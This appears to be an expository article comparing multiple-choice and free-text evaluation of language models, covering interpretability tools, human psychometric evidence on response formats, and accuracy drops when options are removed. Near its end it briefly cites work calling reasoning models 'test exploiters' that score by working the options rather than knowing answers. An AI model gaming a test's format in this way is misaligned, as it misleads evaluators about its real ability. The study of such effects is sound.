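# Do mechanisms found with multiple-choice prompts carry over to free-form model behaviour?

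## What would it mean for a finding to carry over from multiple choice to free text?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its output. Researchers record the numbers inside a network as it runs, work out what information those numbers hold, and change some of them to see what the change does. When the network is a language model, they often give it multiple-choice questions, so that the whole answer is a single letter. Most people use language models to write, though, and nobody can assume that an explanation of the letter also explains the writing. (Educational testers have a much older version of this problem, about whether multiple-choice and written exams measure the same ability in people.)

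### One question in two formats

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested models on a simple question, "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" In the multiple-choice version, the prompt also lists yellow, grey, blue and pink beside the letters A to D, and the model must produce the letter A. In the open version, there is no list and the model must produce the word "yellow". After three worked examples, every model tested got the open version right every time, but some of the same models did badly on the multiple-choice version. They could give the colour but had trouble with symbol binding, the step that links a colour to its letter.

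Even this open version is narrow, because the researchers scored only the first token (a word or piece of a word) that the model produced. Fully free-form generation would also allow an answer such as "Usually yellow, though some varieties are blue."

Researchers commonly score an answer in one of three ways. The first uses answer letters: the researcher runs the model once and takes whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest probability at the last position of the prompt (the decision token).

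One can also score the full text of each option. The researcher appends "yellow" to the question, then "grey", and so on, and adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each:

$$\ell_i = \sum_j \log P(a_i^j \mid x, a_i^{<j})$$

Here $x$ is the question and $a_i^j$ is the $j$-th token of option $i$. In the usual version of this method, the prompt does not list the options. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) calls this the cloze formulation. Every extra token lowers the sum, so long options are at a disadvantage unless the researcher corrects for length, for example by dividing by the number of characters. Another correction subtracts the option's log-probability without the question. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for model evaluation, prescribes different corrections for different benchmarks.

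The choice between letters and option likelihood greatly affects scores, though neither method has the model compose its own answer. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) compared the two in 22 models. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from 57 subjects, the models averaged 63.6% with letters and 40.1% with option likelihood. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the likeliest continuation of a short scene, they averaged 34.4% with letters and 70.8% with option likelihood.

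When a model writes its answer, a person or a second model has to grade it. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave the grading model a reference answer and asked only whether the response matched it. They tested this on hard mathematics problems, where a rule-based checker could verify the answers. A small grading model with the reference answer had an agreement of 0.97 with the checker, where 1 is perfect. A far larger model without the reference answer had an agreement of 0.72. Multiple-choice results on the same problems had an agreement of only 0.26, mostly because the model being tested picked correct options for problems it could not solve in writing.

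Interpretability researchers favour letter answers for practical reasons. A letter is one token with a known right answer, and it makes matched pairs of prompts easy to build. If the question is what colour corn is, moving "yellow" from option A to option B changes the correct letter but not the question. Written answers are harder to match because "Yellow", "It's yellow" and "Corn is yellow" start with different tokens but mean the same thing. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) gives a similar reason for using four-option benchmarks, which made it possible to train classifiers over the answer choices without decoding the exact meaning of an answer. Letters also suit the available methods. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, most current methods for finding circuits (the sub-networks behind a behaviour) explain how a model produces one specific token,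 and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to trace.

### The tools, applied to the corn question

A language model keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for every token in its input. The residual stream is that vector as it passes up through the model's layers. Each layer adds its output to what is already there:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k)$$

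The two terms in the sum are the outputs of the layer's attention module and its feed-forward block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) points out that a researcher can therefore treat anything in the stream, including whatever the model has computed about "yellow", as a combination of contributions from earlier parts of the model.

Each attention head takes a weighted mix of information from earlier positions and writes it into the current one. A head at the decision token can therefore copy the letter next to "yellow" in the lettered prompt, but not in the open version, which has no answer letters.

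From its final state, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. Researchers can also compute logits from an earlier layer in the same way, a technique called the logit lens, to see whether "A" or "yellow" already has the highest score there.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something, here the colour, from the model's activations (its internal numbers). If it works on new questions, the information is present in readable form, but this does not show that the model uses it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists among the limits of probes that they detect correlations, not causal variables. A probe trained on lettered prompts can also learn the letter instead of the colour. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026)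 avoids this by randomising which letter each answer gets and labelling the data by content.

Activation patching tests which internal states the model uses to choose its answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues run the prompt once with "yellow" as option A and once with "yellow" as option B. They then repeat the first run, but replace one internal state with the corresponding state from the second. If the output switches to B, that state held the information that determined the choice.

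A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to the residual stream while the model runs. It is usually the average state on one set of prompts minus the average state on a contrasting set. A vector built from prompts where A is right minus prompts where B is right may push the model towards the letter A, which doesn't help in free text because there are no lettered options. A vector built from "yellow" answers minus "blue" answers might work in both formats.

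Sparse-autoencoder features come from a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Many of these directions have a recognisable meaning. For example, one might be active on yellow things and another just before a letter answer. The training text affects which directions the dictionary contains. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case in which dictionaries trained on ordinary web-style text had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while dictionaries trained on chat-formatted text had one.

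### Four things that "transfer" can mean

Someone who reports that a multiple-choice finding transfers to free text could be making any of these claims:

1. The same information is readable in both formats. A probe that picks out "yellow" in the lettered prompt also picks it out when the options are gone.
2. The same components do the work. The heads and layers that matter for producing "A" also matter for producing "yellow".
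3. The same intervention has the same effect. A vector that moves the model from the letter for yellow to the letter for blue also makes it write "blue".
4. A measurement in one format predicts behaviour in the other. The letter, or something recorded inside the model while it picks the letter, indicates what the model will write.

People slide between these easily, and small cases show why they should not.

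A probe can find information inside a model that doesn't appear in what the model writes. Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, tested 18 models on mythological figures from ten cultures. A probe identified a figure's culture 79% of the time. The models picked the right figure from ten options 67% of the time, but named it without the list only 26% of the time. In one model, Phi-4, the probe and multiple-choice scores were both 86%, but only 31% of its written answers were right. The authors attribute the gap to generation. They may be right, but the probe goes from name to culture, while the written task goes from culture to name, which may be harder. Spelling alone was also enough for a classifier to identify the culture 60% of the time.

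Nor does readable information give control. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, had a model write free-text responses to 400 patient cases, 144 of them hazardous. The model flagged 45% of the hazards. A probe on its activations ranked hazardous cases above harmless ones 98% of the time. Yet when the researchers turned up the 20 sparse-autoencoder features most associated with hazards, they corrected none of the 79 misses. Their strongest steering vector corrected 19 and spoiled 4 of the 65 correct detections. (The 45% and the 98% are different kinds of measure, so the gap between them is not really "53 percentage points", as the authors have it. The failure of the interventions does not depend on that subtraction.)

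Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) report a case more relevant to multiple choice in *From Parameters to Answers*. They asked three small models which continent a country is in, and used questions with noun answers to work out how to shift the internal state from "Africa" towards "Asia". The same shift also moved adjective answers from "African" towards "Asian" in all three models. They then had the models answer in arbitrary codes that the prompt defined, such as "dax" for Africa. Option letters are arbitrary codes too. The shift worked for only one of five usable codings in one model, and for none of four and none of two in the others. In two of the models, Qwen and Llama, the layers where continent information mattered were still the same for nouns and codes, so the rough location carried over but the intervention mostly did not. The experiment is small, with six questions used to fit each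 shift, and it scored two fixed candidate answers instead of free writing, but it gives some reason to doubt that an intervention that works on letters will work on words.

Conversely, behaviour can stay the same while the components that produce it change. Barez and colleagues describe research in which the components that carried out an algorithm changed during training while the algorithm persisted. They also warn that a steering vector can produce the expected behaviour through an unintended pathway. A similar effect in multiple choice and free text is therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

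Results in one format can fail to predict results in the other even when the averages are close. *ClinEdge* (2026), a benchmark of difficult real patient cases, includes results for seven models on six scenarios in both formats, which makes 42 pairs. The models passed 8 of the multiple-choice versions and 12 of the free-text ones. They passed both versions in only 2 pairs, about what one would expect if the two results were unrelated. They failed both in 24 pairs and passed only one version in the other 16. One spinal case supplied 6 of those 16 disagreements, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but the results show that a modest difference in averages can hide many disagreements on individual cases.

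### What changes when the options go

Removing the list changes at least four things together, and a difference in results could come from any of them.

The answers are no longer in the prompt. Chandak and colleagues argue that listing them turns the task from producing a right answer into telling it apart from wrong ones. They trained a small model to choose from the options alone, with the question deleted. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 83% on a two-option version of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. A circuit found on such items could partly be a circuit for spotting which option looks different. (The corn question is unusual in this respect, since its first sentence gives the colour away in both formats.)

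In free text, the model can hedge, ask for more information or refuse instead of choosing an answer. A researcher who compares the probabilities of four answer letters always gets a winner, even if all four probabilities are tiny. *My Answer is C* (2024) found a large mismatch between the letter ranked highest at the first token and what the instruction-tuned models of the time went on to write. Its main concern was sensitive topics, where models are likely to refuse.

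A free-text answer also runs over many tokens. A researcher has to choose where in the answer to apply a probe or add a vector. Each token depends on the ones the model has already written, so the effect of a small change near the start can grow or fade as the answer continues.

Finally, the scoring is different, and this alone can have a large effect. In *Look at the Text* (2024), an instruction-tuned Gemma 7B model scored 30.2% on MMLU by first-token probability and 50.8% when the researchers took the choice from its written reply, though the prompt listed the options both times. A Mistral model of the same size scored about the same with either method (53.2% and 53.6%). Graders of open answers also make mistakes. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) gathers earlier findings that models used as judges can be biased, inconsistent and open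 to manipulation.

### When the model reasons before it answers

So far we have assumed that the model decides at the decision token. But many current models write out their reasoning before they give a letter, so they may decide well after the end of the prompt.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) tests this with synthetic reasoning problems and a prompt that requires a written rationale before the answer. At the end of the prompt, a probe recovered the final answer 17.8% of the time, against a chance rate of 18.0%. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found a similar pattern in arithmetic. When researchers stopped small Qwen models after each reasoning step and made them answer, the models rarely gave the right answer early on but did so more often after later steps. *Why2Speak* (2026) examines a model that can act or abstain. Through the first three-quarters of the model's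 reasoning, a probe predicted the decision only slightly better than a classifier that used the text alone (0.64 to 0.68 against 0.63, where 0.5 is chance). At the end of the reasoning, the probe scored 0.976, but the paper notes that it may by then be detecting what the model has just written.

However, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could read a reasoning model's decision to call an external tool before it generated anything, in some cases before the first token of reasoning. Steering along the direction used to read the decision flipped the behaviour in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. The late decision in *Why2Speak* does not fit a simple split in which arithmetic has to be worked out in the generated text while a simple choice of action can be settled in advance, so for now a researcher probably has to check each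 task separately.

The two formats overlap when a reasoning model answers a multiple-choice question, because it writes free text until the last few tokens, where it gives a letter. A state recorded at the end of the prompt may then show how the model has processed the question, while a state recorded just before the letter may show only that the model is copying a conclusion it has already written.

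## Do multiple-choice and written-answer tests measure the same thing in people?

Researchers in educational testing have compared the two formats since at least the 1970s. They use "constructed response" to mean a written answer and "construct" to mean the ability a test is designed to measure. They cannot record what happens inside a pupil's head during an exam, so most of their evidence comes from the scores of large groups.

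Suppose a teacher gives a class two history tests, one multiple-choice and one written. If both measure knowledge of history, the pupils who do well on one should do well on the other. The match won't be exact, because luck, tiredness and the choice of questions affect every score. Schult and Sparfeldt (2016), in *Reliability and Validity of PIRLS and TIMSS*, give the usual criterion for construct equivalence: the correlation between the two sets of scores should approach 1 once the researcher has corrected it for measurement error. (A correlation of 1 means that anyone who knew a pupil's score on one test could work out the score on the other. A correlation of 0 means that the scores have no linear relation.)

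Messick (1991), in *Trait Equivalence as Construct Validity of Score Interpretation Across Multiple Methods*, argues that multiple-choice and written scores should both correlate highly with each other and relate to other measures in similar ways. If written history scores correlated with neat handwriting and multiple-choice scores did not, the written test would be measuring handwriting as well as history.

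### Correcting a correlation for measurement error

Random error makes relationships look weaker than they are, and DeGeest and Schmidt (2011) describe this as its main effect. To correct for it, a researcher needs to know each test's reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. Reliability runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no error).

The correction takes only a few steps. Treat each observed score as a true score plus an error, so that $X = T_X + E_X$ and $Y = T_Y + E_Y$. If the errors are random and unrelated, they spread out the scores on each test but add nothing to the covariance between the tests. The variance of the true scores is smaller than the variance of the observed scores: it is $r_{xx}\mathrm{Var}(X)$ for one test and $r_{yy}\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ for the other, where $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the reliabilities. Dividing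 the covariance by the spread of the true scores instead of the observed ones gives

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\, r_{yy}}}$$

Psychologists call this the correction for attenuation. As an invented example, suppose the two history tests correlate at 0.67 and have reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.75. Dividing 0.67 by the square root of 0.80 × 0.75 gives a corrected correlation of about 0.86. The tests then share roughly 75% of their true variance, compared with 45% for the raw scores. The relationship is close, but one test may still measure something the other doesn't.

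The formula also implies that two tests of exactly the same ability cannot be expected to correlate above $\sqrt{r_{xx}\, r_{yy}}$. This ceiling can be low for real school tests. *An Investigation of Item Type in a Standards-Based Assessment* (Hollingworth, Beard and Proctor, 2007) reports reliabilities for short tests that pupils in Ohio took. In eighth-grade mathematics, the reliability was 0.64 for the multiple-choice part and 0.58 for the written part, so the ceiling was about 0.61. In fourth-grade mathematics, the reliabilities were 0.32 and 0.67, so the ceiling was about 0.46.

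The corrected correlation depends heavily on the reliability estimates. If the history tests had reliabilities of 0.70 and 0.65, the same raw correlation of 0.67 would become 0.99, and the teacher would conclude that the formats were equivalent. Errors on the two tests can also be related. A pupil who sits both on the same bad morning loses marks on both, which raises the raw correlation, whereas unreliability lowers it. A narrow range of ability among the test-takers also lowers it, so software such as Stata's *meta psycorr* command can correct for restricted range as well as for unreliability.

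Many studies use factor analysis instead of this formula. A factor is an unobserved quantity, such as mathematical ability, that would account for the correlations among many questions or tests. The researcher fits one model with a single factor for all the questions and another with a separate factor for each format, then checks whether the separate factors improve the fit. Because factors represent what the questions have in common, they leave out most of the random error, so the correlation between two factors is already corrected for most of that error.

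### What studies of particular tests found

Traub and Fisher (1977), in *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests*, put the same questions into three formats: written answers, ordinary multiple choice, and Coombs multiple choice, in which test-takers mark the options they believe to be wrong. They used two sets of mathematical reasoning questions and two sets of verbal comprehension questions, and gave the resulting 12 tests to 199 eighth-grade pupils. After allowing for differences in error and in the scale of the scores, they rejected equivalence in only two comparisons, those between written verbal comprehension and each of its multiple-choice versions.

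In case the formats measured different things, they had also tested the pupils' recall memory, recognition memory, willingness to take risks and ability to follow directions. None of these correlated as expected with the minor factors in the data, and only one of those factors looked even slightly like a format factor. So the formats may have measured different things for verbal comprehension, but the data did not support the obvious explanations. The sample of 199 pupils was also modest for 12 tests, and failing to reject equivalence in mathematics is weaker evidence than demonstrating it.

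In *Free-Response and Multiple-Choice Items*, Bennett, Rock and Wang (1990) looked at the Advanced Placement exam in computer science, which American secondary-school pupils take after a year-long college-level course. They split the test-takers at random into two halves, and a single factor fitted the scores best in each half. They suggest that the two kinds of question may call on overlapping processes, or that a one-year course may give pupils little opportunity to develop separate skills. If every pupil learns to read and write programs in the same lessons, scores on the two skills will rise and fall together even if they are quite different activities.

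Schult and Sparfeldt report that Thissen, Wainer and Wang (1994) reached a broadly similar conclusion about two tests that mixed the formats. Hollingworth and colleagues report a similar result from Bridgeman (1992) for the quantitative section of the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an American admissions test for postgraduate study. *Expert-system scores for complex constructed-response quantitative items* used a computer program to mark longer written solutions, and its results were a little less clear-cut. They could be described with two highly correlated but separate dimensions, one for the ordinary GRE quantitative score and one for the written solutions.

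Hollingworth and colleagues analysed exam results from 3,918 Ohio pupils in grades 3 to 8. In every grade, for both reading and mathematics, a statistical test found no significant sign of more than one ability behind the scores. However, they acknowledge that the test had too little power when two abilities correlated at 0.7 and the exam had about 20 questions. Their exams had 19 to 23 questions, so the test could easily have missed a real difference between the formats.

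Goecke, Staab and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Worrying about Multiple-Choice*, provide better evidence on factual knowledge. They used 72 general-knowledge questions, such as "What is the capital of Sweden?", in three formats: with four options, with an empty text box, and with a text box and a cue such as the first letter of the answer. In their second study, 300 adults answered 24 questions in each format. A model with a separate factor for each format fitted no better than a model with a single factor (p = 0.49), while a model with separate factors for natural sciences, social sciences, humanities and life sciences fitted far better. How people ranked relative to each other therefore depended on the subject of the questions, but not on whether the questions came with options.

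Participants took the tests online without supervision, and some probably looked up answers. People who switched browser tabs more often scored higher in all three formats. Looking up answers would make the formats seem more alike, since a search engine helps with all of them. The results still held when the researchers accounted for tab switching, but they note that this would miss anyone who used a second device.

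Schult and Sparfeldt address Messick's further requirement that the two scores relate to other measures in the same way. They took German fourth-graders' scores on two international assessments, PIRLS for reading and TIMSS for mathematics, and correlated the scores for each format with school grades. The correlations were about 0.5 for both formats, with a difference between formats of 0.01 in reading and 0.02 in mathematics.

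Agreement between the two formats is partly a result of how such assessments are designed. In a 2002 paper quoted by Hollingworth and colleagues, Rodriguez wrote of whether the formats measure the same behaviour, "They do if we write them to do so." Designers usually want all the questions to measure one thing, and they often drop questions that fit badly in pretests. A written question that picked up some skill multiple choice cannot reach might therefore never have made it into the final test.

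Schult and Sparfeldt cite two studies that found less agreement between the formats. In Lissitz, Hou and Slater (2012), the correlations between the multiple-choice and written-answer factors ranged from 0.74 to 0.94. In Rauch and Hartig (2010), reading questions with written answers measured a separate factor in addition to general reading ability.

### Why two meta-analyses seem to disagree

Rodriguez (2003) combined earlier research and concluded that scores on multiple-choice and written-answer tests have a correlation close to 1 when both use the same stem (the question without its options). Breuer, Scherndl and Ortner (2023), in *Effects of response format on achievement and aptitude assessment results*, combined 102 studies and found a mean correlation of 0.67. Taken alone, the first figure could seem to prove that the formats are equivalent, and the second that they share less than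 half their variance.

| | Rodriguez (2003) | Breuer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 67 | 102 (34 with correlations, 81 with differences in score) |
| Mean correlation, uncorrected | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Same stem in both formats | close to 1, corrected | probably 0.85, uncorrected |
| Different stems | lower | probably 0.62, uncorrected |
| Difference in difficulty | not covered | written answers harder by 0.65 standard deviations |

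Most of the disagreement disappears in the second row. Breuer and colleagues found a mean correlation of 0.67 without correcting for unreliability, and they report that Rodriguez's uncorrected mean was the same. Rodriguez then applied the correction and singled out the studies that used the same question stems in both formats.

Breuer and colleagues don't report what the average correlation of 0.67 would become after correction for unreliability. If the multiple-choice tests had a reliability of 0.80, written tests with a reliability of 0.56 would be enough to raise it to a perfect correlation. That is plausible, since the written parts of the Ohio tests had reliabilities between 0.36 and 0.71. The newer average is therefore compatible both with equivalence and with the 0.86 of the invented example.

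Breuer and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.80 between multiple choice and short written answers, but only 0.46 between multiple choice and essays (from 16 correlations). Measurement error alone could explain the essay figure only if essay scores had a reliability of about 0.26, again assuming 0.80 for the multiple-choice tests. Essay marking is notoriously noisy, but that would be very low even for essays. It seems more likely that essays also measure something else, such as the ability to organise an argument.

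In Breuer and colleagues' table, the labels for tests with the same question stems and tests with different stems are probably swapped. The table gives a correlation of 0.62 for the same stems, based on 86 correlations, and 0.85 for different stems, based on 12. But they also state that 79% of the 34 studies used different stems, and those 27 studies must have supplied more than 12 correlations. Rodriguez found a higher correlation for tests with the same stems, so if the labels are swapped, the two meta-analyses agree on the direction of the effect. Either way, the difference in Breuer and colleagues' analysis fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.064).

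Two other choices by Breuer and colleagues affect the newer average. They removed correlations above 0.90 as outliers, which excludes some of the strongest evidence for equivalence. Yet they report averages as high as 1.00 for some groups of mathematics tests, which is hard to reconcile with that rule, so these subgroups deserve little weight. They also combined very different kinds of tests. The average correlation was 0.85 for quantitative tests and 0.64 for reading and writing, and results varied so much between studies that the overall mean of 0.67 is not a good guess for any particular pair of tests.

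### A harder test can measure the same thing

Written-answer questions are clearly harder than multiple-choice ones. Across 81 studies, Breuer and colleagues found that people scored 0.65 standard deviations higher on closed questions (mostly multiple choice) than on written ones. If scores follow a bell curve, the average written score would fall at about the 26th percentile of multiple-choice scores.

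A difference in average scores has little bearing on whether the tests measure the same construct, because a correlation does not depend on the average of either set of scores. If a teacher took 20 marks off everyone's written paper, its correlation with the multiple-choice paper would not change.

Guessing shows how a format can change scores without changing what they measure. Imagine that a person knows the answers to a share $K$ of the questions and guesses blindly among four options on the rest. The expected score is

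$$S = K + \tfrac{1}{4}(1-K)$$

Someone who knows 40% of the answers gets 55%, and someone who knows 70% gets 77.5%. Guessing raises the weaker person's score more, but the order stays the same. Because the expected score $S$ is a straight-line function of knowledge $K$, the two would correlate perfectly. Guessing also adds random noise to the actual scores, but the correction for attenuation accounts for that.

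People also use the options for more than guessing. The first study by Goecke and colleagues had 142 participants and presented each question in all three formats, but nobody saw the same question twice. Their statistical model implies that a typical participant would get a typical question right about 55% of the time with options, 32% with a cue and 21% with an empty box. Blind guessing would raise the 21% to about 41%. The remaining 14 points must come from something else, such as recognising an answer that one could not recall or ruling out obviously wrong options.

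That doesn't affect the ranking as long as everyone benefits in a similar way, but it can when some people use the options better than others. Suppose Anna knows 50% of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest, for an expected score of 62.5%. Ben knows only 45%, but on the rest he can always eliminate two wrong options and guess between the other two, for an expected score of 72.5%. Anna would score higher on the written test, but lower on the multiple-choice one.

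Breuer and colleagues found that the gap between men's and women's scores depended slightly on question format. In reading and writing, women scored higher than men on open questions (by 0.14 standard deviations), but not on closed ones. Across all subjects, men's advantage was 0.12 standard deviations on closed questions and 0.06 on open ones. Earlier research suggests that men guess more readily, which might explain part of the difference. Yet test anxiety and willingness to take risks, the two traits one would most expect to matter, each had the same correlation with scores in both formats (−0.23 for anxiety and 0.14 for risk-taking). Motivation to achieve correlated more strongly with scores on open questions (0.39) than on closed ones (0.17), the opposite of what the researchers had predicted, though that comparison used only five results.

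The size of the gap between multiple-choice and written scores is a very poor guide to whether the two tests rank people alike. If large gaps in difficulty came from the tests measuring very different things, the studies with the biggest gaps should also have the lowest correlations between the two sets of scores. Breuer and colleagues checked this for 39 results that had both figures and found a relation of −0.03, which is practically zero.

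The cause of the gap is somewhat uncertain. Breuer and colleagues report that it was smaller when the stems were the same (0.52 against 0.88). But In'nami and Koizumi, summarising their earlier meta-analysis of reading and listening tests, report that it was larger with the same stems. Given the likely labelling error in the correlations, these labels need checking too.

### Different ways to reach the same answer

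Suppose a pupil has to find $x$ in the equation $3x + 7 = 22$, with the options 3, 4, 5 and 6. The pupil can subtract 7 from both sides and divide by 3, or try the options. Three gives 16, four gives 19 and five gives 22, so the answer is 5. Trying the options requires multiplication and addition, but no algebra.

Without the options, the pupil has to solve the equation or guess numbers until one works. Still, the two versions could rank a class in the same order, with a correlation of 1, even if every pupil solved the equation in the written version and tried out the options in the multiple-choice version. Pupils who are good at algebra are usually good at arithmetic too, and they are the ones who will check their work.

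Scores on the two formats might differ more with a different equation. For $x^3 - 4x = 15$ with the options 2, 3, 4 and 5, a pupil can find the answer, 3, in a few seconds by trying the options, but solving the equation from scratch is well beyond most pupils. The two methods are the same as before, but many people will now succeed with only one of them. Whether the difference in method affects the correlation between the scores therefore depends on which questions the tester chose.

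Psychologists have long debated whether recognising an answer and recalling it are fundamentally different memory processes, a view Goecke and colleagues call the discontinuity hypothesis. On this view, recall involves searching memory and then making a decision about what the search turned up, while recognition needs only the decision. If these were separate abilities, multiple-choice and written-answer tests should have ranked people differently in Goecke and colleagues' study, but they didn't. Goecke and colleagues accept that the processes may still differ, and claim only that someone who wants to compare people can neglect the difference.

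They also doubt that "recognition" is a good description of how people answer multiple-choice questions. Some people might remember the answer outright, while others might weigh how plausible each option is, eliminate the wrong ones or guess correctly. The same person might use different methods on different questions, so even one person's score can reflect a mixture of processes, and it doesn't show how much each contributed.

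Studies of test-taking give more direct evidence that the options let people find answers in ways the test's designers did not intend. Among the work that Goecke and colleagues cite, Coleman and colleagues (2010) found that university students scored well above chance on reading comprehension questions without seeing the passages. Becker and colleagues (2016) studied puzzles in which people complete a pattern of figures, and found that scores agreed better with related measures when people could not work by elimination. Rowley (1974), whom Hollingworth and colleagues cite, found that multiple choice favoured ninth-graders who were skilled at taking tests. Chandak and colleagues showed that a small language model can also learn to score above chance from the options alone.

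Written answers can also expose differences that scores conceal. Birenbaum and Tatsuoka (1987), again as Hollingworth and colleagues report, gave eighth-graders open questions on fractions. They accepted that the two formats measured the same construct, but the written answers gave them a better view of the misconceptions behind wrong answers. A pupil who adds the numerators and the denominators separately will write 2/5 for 1/2 + 1/3. On a multiple-choice test, that pupil may find that 2/5 isn't there, have another think, and pick the right answer for no good reason. (A tester can avoid this by building the options out of common mistakes.)

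Even so, people talk about the processes behind test answers with more confidence than the direct evidence supports. *Differences in Reaction to Immediate Feedback and Opportunity to Revise Answers*, a study of eighth-grade mathematics, notes that there are many reasons to expect the formats to make different mental demands but little empirical evidence that they do. Messick distinguishes a psychometric perspective on this problem, which compares scores, from a cognitive-experimental one, which investigates how people arrive at their answers. Most of the large studies take the psychometric perspective, so there is a lot of evidence about how people rank on each format and rather little about how they reach their answers.

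### What the human evidence implies for language models

The best argument for applying these results to models is that the human correlations could easily have been lower. People differ greatly in what they have read and how they learned it. If choosing an answer and producing one relied on separate stores of knowledge, some people would have much more in one than the other, and the two formats would rank people differently. Goecke and colleagues did not detect such a difference for short factual questions. The simplest explanation is that people have two ways of retrieving answers from the same store of knowledge.

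A language model also has to get from "corn" to "yellow" whether it outputs the word or the letter next to it, and there is no obvious reason why training would make it learn the fact twice. If it learned the fact once, a probe or circuit for the fact, rather than the letter, has a fair chance of applying in both formats. Researchers can test this more cleanly in models than in people, because a person who has seen the four options will remember them when answering the written version, while researchers can start a model afresh for each version.

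The main problem with the argument is that a correlation across people can only pick up things that differ between people. To see why, write person $i$'s scores on the two tests as

$$M_i = K_i + B, \qquad W_i = K_i + C$$

where $K_i$ is what the person knows, $B$ is the effect of everything that is special to multiple choice, and $C$ is the effect of everything that is special to writing. If $B$ and $C$ are the same for everybody, the correlation between $M$ and $W$ is exactly 1. This is true however complicated the processes behind $B$ and $C$ are, and even if they have nothing in common.

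Symbol binding, the step of matching an answer to its letter, is an example. Practically every adult who can take a multiple-choice test can match "yellow" to the letter A, so this step has almost no effect on who scores higher, and studies of people would never detect it. But language models can fail at it, as some did on the corn question. A researcher who traces how a model arrives at "A" will be studying this step among others, and correlations between human test scores can't show whether it plays any part in writing.

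More generally, a pattern across individuals can be the opposite of the process within one of them. Fast typists may make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, but any one typist who tries to type faster will probably make more. A claim about a circuit concerns the process within one system, so it is comparable to the claim about one typist speeding up.

Correlating test scores across language models instead of people would still not show whether any model uses the same components for both kinds of test. Across a hundred models, the correlation would probably be high, if only because bigger and newer models tend to be better at most things. It would be evidence that a model's multiple-choice score predicts its standing on the written test.

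Total scores also don't show what happens on single questions. In the second study by Goecke and colleagues, no question appeared in more than one format, so the near-perfect agreement is between overall levels of knowledge. Two people with the same totals may know quite different facts, and the same person might recognise an answer but later fail to recall it. Interpretability researchers, however, usually want to know what a model will do with specific prompts.

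The argument against the analogy seems stronger for claims about mechanisms, but the argument for it has some force for claims about information. The human results make it reasonable to expect that a model's factual knowledge, measured with multiple choice, will partly predict its short written answers. They give less reason to expect this for long answers, because essay scores correlated only weakly with multiple-choice scores. They give no reason to expect that the attention heads involved in choosing between A and B will also be the ones involved in generating an essay.

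## Do models give the same answers when the options are removed?

Language models, like people, usually score lower on a knowledge test when the answer options are removed. The size of the drop depends on the test and the grading, and part of it is the loss of lucky guesses.

### The same science questions with and without options

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared multiple-choice and free-form answers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level physics, chemistry and biology questions with four options each. Chen deleted the options and had 18 models answer in their own words. Among the 11 models that also had multiple-choice results on the same questions, mean accuracy fell from 66% with the options to 51% without them, and the best model's accuracy fell from 91% to 77%.

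A panel of five language models graded the written answers against a reference answer by majority vote, with ties counted as wrong. No model graded its own answers. The graders agreed well with each other (Cohen's kappa was between 0.73 and 0.92 for each pair, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but no human checked the grades. Some models used up their token limit on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, so Chen reran those questions with a higher limit instead of marking them wrong. Even so, only 79 of 130 questions had a gradable answer from all 18 models, and the excluded questions were harder than the rest.

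### How much of the drop is lost guesses?

A model that has no idea of the answer still has a one-in-four chance when it can see four options. The guessing formula from the human tests, $S = K + \tfrac{1}{4}(1-K)$, shows how much this is worth. If the written score measures what the models know, $K$ is 0.51 and the expected multiple-choice score is

$$0.51 + \tfrac{1}{4} \times 0.49 \approx 0.63$$

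The actual score was 0.66, so guessing could explain about 12 of the 15 points. The remaining 3 points amount to roughly two questions out of 79 for an average model.

It explains much less for the best model. A written score of 0.77 should become 0.83 with guessing, but the best multiple-choice score was 0.91. That leaves 8 of the 14 points, or six or seven questions. (If different models came top in the two formats, the multiple-choice winner wrote fewer than 77% of the answers correctly, and its unexplained gap is even larger.)

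With options, the average model would have to get right 31% of the questions it missed when writing its own answers (0.15 out of 0.49), which is not far above the 25% expected from blind guessing. For the best model, the share is 61% (0.14 out of 0.23).

These calculations rest on assumptions that are not quite true. They assume that a model either knows an answer or knows nothing about it and picks evenly among the four options, that the options never mislead a model that could have answered without them, and that the written score is a fair measure of knowledge. A model that half remembers a fact will do better than one in four, while a model with a firm misconception will do worse if that misconception is among the options. These errors push in opposite directions, so the near match between 0.63 and 0.66 shows that guessing could produce most of the average gap, but does not show that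 it did.

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, use the same correction to define a measure they call exploitation:

$$E = \left(A_{MC} - \tfrac{1}{k}\right) - A_{FT} \cdot \tfrac{k-1}{k}$$

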